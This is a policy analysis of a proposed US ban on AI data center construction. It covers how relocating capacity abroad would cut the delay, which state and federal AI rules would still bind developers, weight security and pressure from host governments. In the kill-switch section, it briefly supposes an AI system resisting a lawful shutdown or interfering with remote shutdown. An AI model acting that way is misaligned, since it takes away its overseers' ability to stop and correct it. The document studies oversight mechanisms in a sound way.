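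Relocation would add computing capacity abroad, which would shorten the delay a ban causes in AI development. It could also make developers harder to supervise and their models easier to steal, and an international limit might need the consent of more governments. Even if most of the delay remained, the newest models could end up in less secure data centers.

### How much of the delay would survive

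Suppose the world has 40 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2027. Without a ban, it adds 10 gigawatts a year in the United States and 3 elsewhere. A ban blocks the US additions, but developers build 40% of the blocked capacity abroad, two years late. For example, of the 10 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2027, 4 open abroad in 2029. These figures and the results below are illustrations, not forecasts.

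| End of | World capacity without a ban | World capacity with a ban | Shortfall | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 53 GW | 43 GW | 10 GW | 9 months |
| 2028 | 66 GW | 46 GW | 20 GW | 18 months |
| 2029 | 79 GW | 53 GW | 26 GW | 24 months |
| 2030 | 92 GW | 60 GW | 32 GW | 30 months |
| 2031 | 105 GW | 67 GW | 38 GW | 35 months |

With the ban, the world reaches 53 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 2027, so it is two years behind. The delay keeps growing because most of the blocked capacity never reappears. If L is the leakage rate, d is how many years late the relocated capacity opens, and T is the number of years since the ban began (T must be at least d), then

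years behind = (10 ÷ 13) × [(1 − L) × T + L × d]

The first term in the brackets comes from capacity that nobody rebuilds, and the second from capacity that will be rebuilt but isn't finished yet. The next table shows how many months behind the world would be after five years of the ban, compared with no ban.

| Leakage rate | Opens 6 months late | 1 year late | 2 years late | 3 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
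| 20% | 38 | 39 | 41 | 42 |
| 40% | 30 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| 70% | 17 | 20 | 27 | 33 |
| 100% | 5 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

Whether a delay is trivial depends on how long lawmakers need. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in June 2025. After the negotiations described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after it passed. A delay of five or nine months would be too short for even a state law of this kind. The delay would be that short only if nearly all the blocked capacity moved abroad within about a year. Host countries could probably absorb no more than half of it by the end of 2031, so relocation alone is unlikely to eliminate the delay in total capacity.

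But the example assumes that construction elsewhere never speeds up by itself. If the 22% of new AI compute that goes to other countries kept growing at the recent worldwide rate of about 2.5-fold a year, it would match today's worldwide total in about 20 months. Even with no leakage, the ban would then delay the world by at most about 20 months, however long it lasted. Other countries would struggle to keep up that pace for years, especially China, which can't buy the best chips. The real delay would probably be between 20 months and the figures in the tables.

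A ban might delay frontier models much less than it delays construction. Suppose that without a ban, the leading laboratories would have used half of the 79 gigawatts at the end of 2029. Under the ban, they could have the same amount by raising their share of the remaining 53 gigawatts from half to three-quarters, which would leave everyone else about 13 gigawatts instead of nearly 40. In that case, the ban would make AI services scarce and expensive without slowing the training that most worries its sponsors. Laboratories might not be able to afford that much, but they would probably outbid many other customers.

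Some of the delay would also disappear after the ban. If Congress ended the ban after two years, world capacity would be 20 gigawatts below its old path. Developers would open 8 of those gigawatts abroad in the next two years. If they also built 15 gigawatts a year in the United States instead of 10, world capacity would be back on its old path by mid-2031.

### Which American rules follow a developer abroad

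Delay helps safety only if governments use it to make rules that still bind developers who have moved abroad. No single federal law governs AI development, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The main safety duties for frontier developers come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an American company that trained its models abroad would still have to meet most of them.

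The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. The definition has no location requirement. A 100-megawatt site with 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could reach that total in about 33 days, if each chip did 10^15 useful calculations a second. So the law could cover a training run at a fairly modest foreign site.

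New York's RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's new law, SB 315, has a similar test, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A company that trained a model in Alberta and sold it in New York City and Chicago would have to obey both laws.

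| State law | Link to the state | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None in the definition of a developer | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly there | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers of advanced models will sell them in all three states.

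The biggest gap in these state laws is before a model's release. If a company trained a model in Alberta and used it only there, for its own research, New York's and Illinois's laws might not apply, though they might if engineers in a New York or Chicago office helped build it. California's law covers internal use directly. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house.

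California's broad reach may be hard to defend in court. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says New York's territorial limit could protect its law from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with commerce beyond the state's borders. Without such a limit, California's law would be more vulnerable to the argument that the state was regulating a computer in Canada. A company might also have a foreign subsidiary do the training and claim that the subsidiary was the developer. That defense would be weak if managers in San Francisco had ordered the work, since the law also covers whoever initiates the training.

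California officials have little power over training even inside the state. SB 53 doesn't let them inspect a data center or stop a training run. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. At the Carnegie study's prices, a busy one-gigawatt site could earn that much in about 20 minutes. Relocation would therefore take away few of officials' current safety powers, though it would do more to limit powers that lawmakers might create later.

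### Inspection, shutdown and court orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows what those powers could look like. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). They will have to reintroduce it in January to pursue it in the new Congress.

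It would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut the systems down. After a serious incident, such as an AI system resisting a lawful shutdown, the homeland security secretary could order a company to stop running the system. Officials would then check that the company had complied, inspecting the site if necessary.

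A shutdown order would still apply to an American company's data centers abroad because it is addressed to the company, which could usually switch off its computers in Alberta from an office in California. If the company refused, a US court could hold it in contempt and fine it. The bill's own penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, less than a third of what a one-gigawatt site could earn, so the threat of a court order would matter more than that penalty.

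American inspectors would usually need the host government's consent to enter a data center abroad, because the bill allows investigations outside the United States only if they are "consistent with applicable law". Canada might consent within hours if the two governments had agreed on a procedure beforehand. Without one, officials would have to negotiate access during an emergency.

That delay would be most dangerous if the AI system had interfered with the remote shutdown, because someone would then have to cut the power at the site. In Ohio, US officials could ask a court to order the landlord or the utility to do it, but in Abu Dhabi, where a local company might own the building, they would depend on the host government.

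The Kill Switch bill would leave another gap, in the US as well as abroad. It covers only companies that offer their systems to others, so it would not cover a new company still training its first model.

The moratorium bill would also let the Energy Department inspect sites, though not AI models, and issue subpoenas to enforce the construction ban and collect data for quarterly reports. The reports would have to include data on electricity, water, noise, emissions, jobs and finances, but not on which models a site trains or how dangerous they are. If a campus moved to Malaysia, the department would probably lose access to this data, but it would lose little information about AI safety.

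Congress could still regulate AI developers that train their models abroad. As of late November, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would block new state duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. If these duties applied to the developer instead of the data center, a company couldn't escape them by training its models in Finland.

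### Theft and pressure from the host government

A trained model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. If someone steals it, no court can ensure that every copy is recovered. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, nonstate groups and insiders among the likely attackers. Besides stealing weights, they might sabotage a site or gain hidden access that lets them manipulate the AI systems running there.

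Many of these threats are much the same in any country. A hacker can attack a network in Ohio from anywhere, and an employee in Texas can take a bribe. Moving a data center abroad mainly changes who can enter the building, who screens the staff and which government can give the operator orders. Brookings notes that host governments may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws don't always fit US interests.

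The research organization RAND has proposed five levels of security for model weights, based on how capable an attacker each should stop. The highest is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. Reaching that level would be especially hard if the host government wanted the weights, because that government could control the roads, power supply, visas and local police.

Keeping training in the United States wouldn't avoid the problem if companies made room for it by moving inference abroad, because every site that runs a model needs a copy of the weights. A company that served its customers from ten foreign sites might put ten copies of its best public model abroad, though it could keep unreleased models at home.

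A company can reduce the risk of its model weights being stolen by running the building with its own vetted staff, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and requiring two people to approve any access. It can also limit how fast data leaves. At 10 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which would give guards time to notice. A training site could operate under that limit for most of a run, because little data has to leave until the end. A site serving millions of customers would need a faster connection, but its operator could still watch for unusual transfers.

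Under these conditions, a new campus in Canada could be safer from thieves than an older American one whose owner had skimped on security. Washington could make the conditions part of a chip license. Brookings also rejects a blanket rule against foreign sites. It asks which work can go to which country under what conditions, and plans to assess the threats in more detail over the coming months. Google, which builds data centers abroad, helps fund the project through its charitable arm, but the paper covers the dangers at far greater length than the benefits.

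Strict conditions offer less protection against a host government that wants to use the site for political pressure. It could hold up a permit or threaten to cut off power during a dispute. Brookings cautiously compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips. If 29 of the 40 gigawatts in the delay example were in the United States at the start, American companies could have a combined 41 gigawatts in the United States and at relocated sites by the end of 2031. If 5 of those were in the UAE, a shutdown there would remove 12% of that capacity, and probably a larger share of the newest chips.

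A construction ban would strengthen the host's position, because a company that lost its campus in Abu Dhabi couldn't replace it with one in Texas. The United States would also have leverage, because the host would need American chips, spare parts and software. The Carnegie study assumes that owners replace their chips every four years, so a site the host seized would soon be outdated without new ones. The host's threats would be most effective in a crisis that lasted weeks or months, because a company wouldn't have time to build elsewhere.

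This pressure could also affect safety rules. If Washington ordered a halt to a training run in the Gulf, the host government might object to losing income or influence, or demand a say in when the run resumed. The danger of attack in the Gulf would remain even if the host cooperated fully.

### More countries to persuade

Relocation would also change which countries have to take part in an international limit. In the delay example, suppose that 4 of the original 40 gigawatts are in China and 7 are in other countries, which is close to the present shares of AI compute, and that China builds half of the 3 gigawatts added outside the United States each year. Without a ban, the United States and China together would host 86% of the world's capacity at the end of 2031. With the ban and 40% leakage, they would host 60%.

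An agreement between those two governments would then leave out two-fifths of the world's capacity. If Washington could also bind American companies abroad, the agreement would cover 78%. Inspectors would still need permission from each host, and some hosts would have new reasons to refuse a limit. Alberta, for example, has little to lose from a cap on AI training today, but if it hosted several gigawatts of American data centers, it would have jobs, tax revenue and gas sales to protect.

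Some new host countries might improve safety, though. Canada and Finland could press for inspections that neither the United States nor China would propose. A country with a large data center also has more to offer in negotiations than one with none.

A US halt might, however, make American demands on other countries more credible. The bill's findings cite a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". A construction freeze would be public and verifiable by satellite, but it wouldn't include China or stop companies from training in existing data centers.

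The findings also include the condition TBPN Digest said was missing. They report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic set a similar condition. A US ban alone would not meet that condition.

Relocation would weaken much of the signal to China that the United States was willing to pause AI development. If American companies kept training in Alberta and Abu Dhabi, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States had moved its AI program instead of pausing it. The credibility argument therefore depends on little frontier training moving abroad, even if most other construction stopped. The gain in credibility is speculative, since Beijing has so far agreed to discuss risks but not limits on compute, while relocation would increase the number of host countries as soon as the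 campuses opened.

### Canada, the Gulf or a foreign rival

The safety effects of relocation depend more on who builds the data centers and where than on how many gigawatts move abroad. One or two large campuses would be enough for a frontier training run, and Canada alone could probably absorb several gigawatts by 2031.

| | American company trains in Canada | American company trains in the Gulf | Foreign rival expands |
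|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in the most capable models | Short once the site opens | Short once the site opens, unless war disrupts it | Longer, if the rival is behind |
| American rules | State laws mostly still apply; inspection needs Canadian help | State laws mostly still apply; inspection needs the host's consent | Apply mainly if the rival sells in the United States |
| Security of the weights | Could match a good US site | Depends heavily on trust in the host government | The rival and its government decide |
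| Pressure on American companies | Possible, but an ally is less likely to use it | Serious if much of their capacity is there | None through hosting, but more competition |
| International agreement | One more ally to include | More hosts with money at stake | Another developer to persuade |

For oversight and security, Canada is clearly the least bad of the three. A supporter who mainly wants to delay frontier models would see less difference between Canada and the Gulf, because a model would arrive equally early from either. The bill's export ban also covers both, since neither has the laws it requires. A narrower export rule could allow some chips into Canada but not into less trusted host countries. That would sacrifice some of the delay, but the training that did move would go where American officials could most easily get help.

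A foreign rival, such as a French or Indian company, might buy chips that an American developer could no longer use. The rival would need time to catch up, so its expansion would at first reduce the delay that the ban's sponsors want by less than an American developer's campus in Alberta would. But American regulators would have far less control over the rival. They could threaten to keep its products out of the US market, but a company that never sold there could ignore the threat, and no government could recall its model weights if it published them.

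The American lead also limits how long a US ban could delay more capable models. Suppose the best foreign laboratory is 12 months behind and has enough chips to keep improving at the same pace. Even if every American laboratory stopped and none moved abroad, the foreign laboratory would match today's best American model after 12 months. After that, it would build the most capable models, and their safety would depend on its own government's rules.
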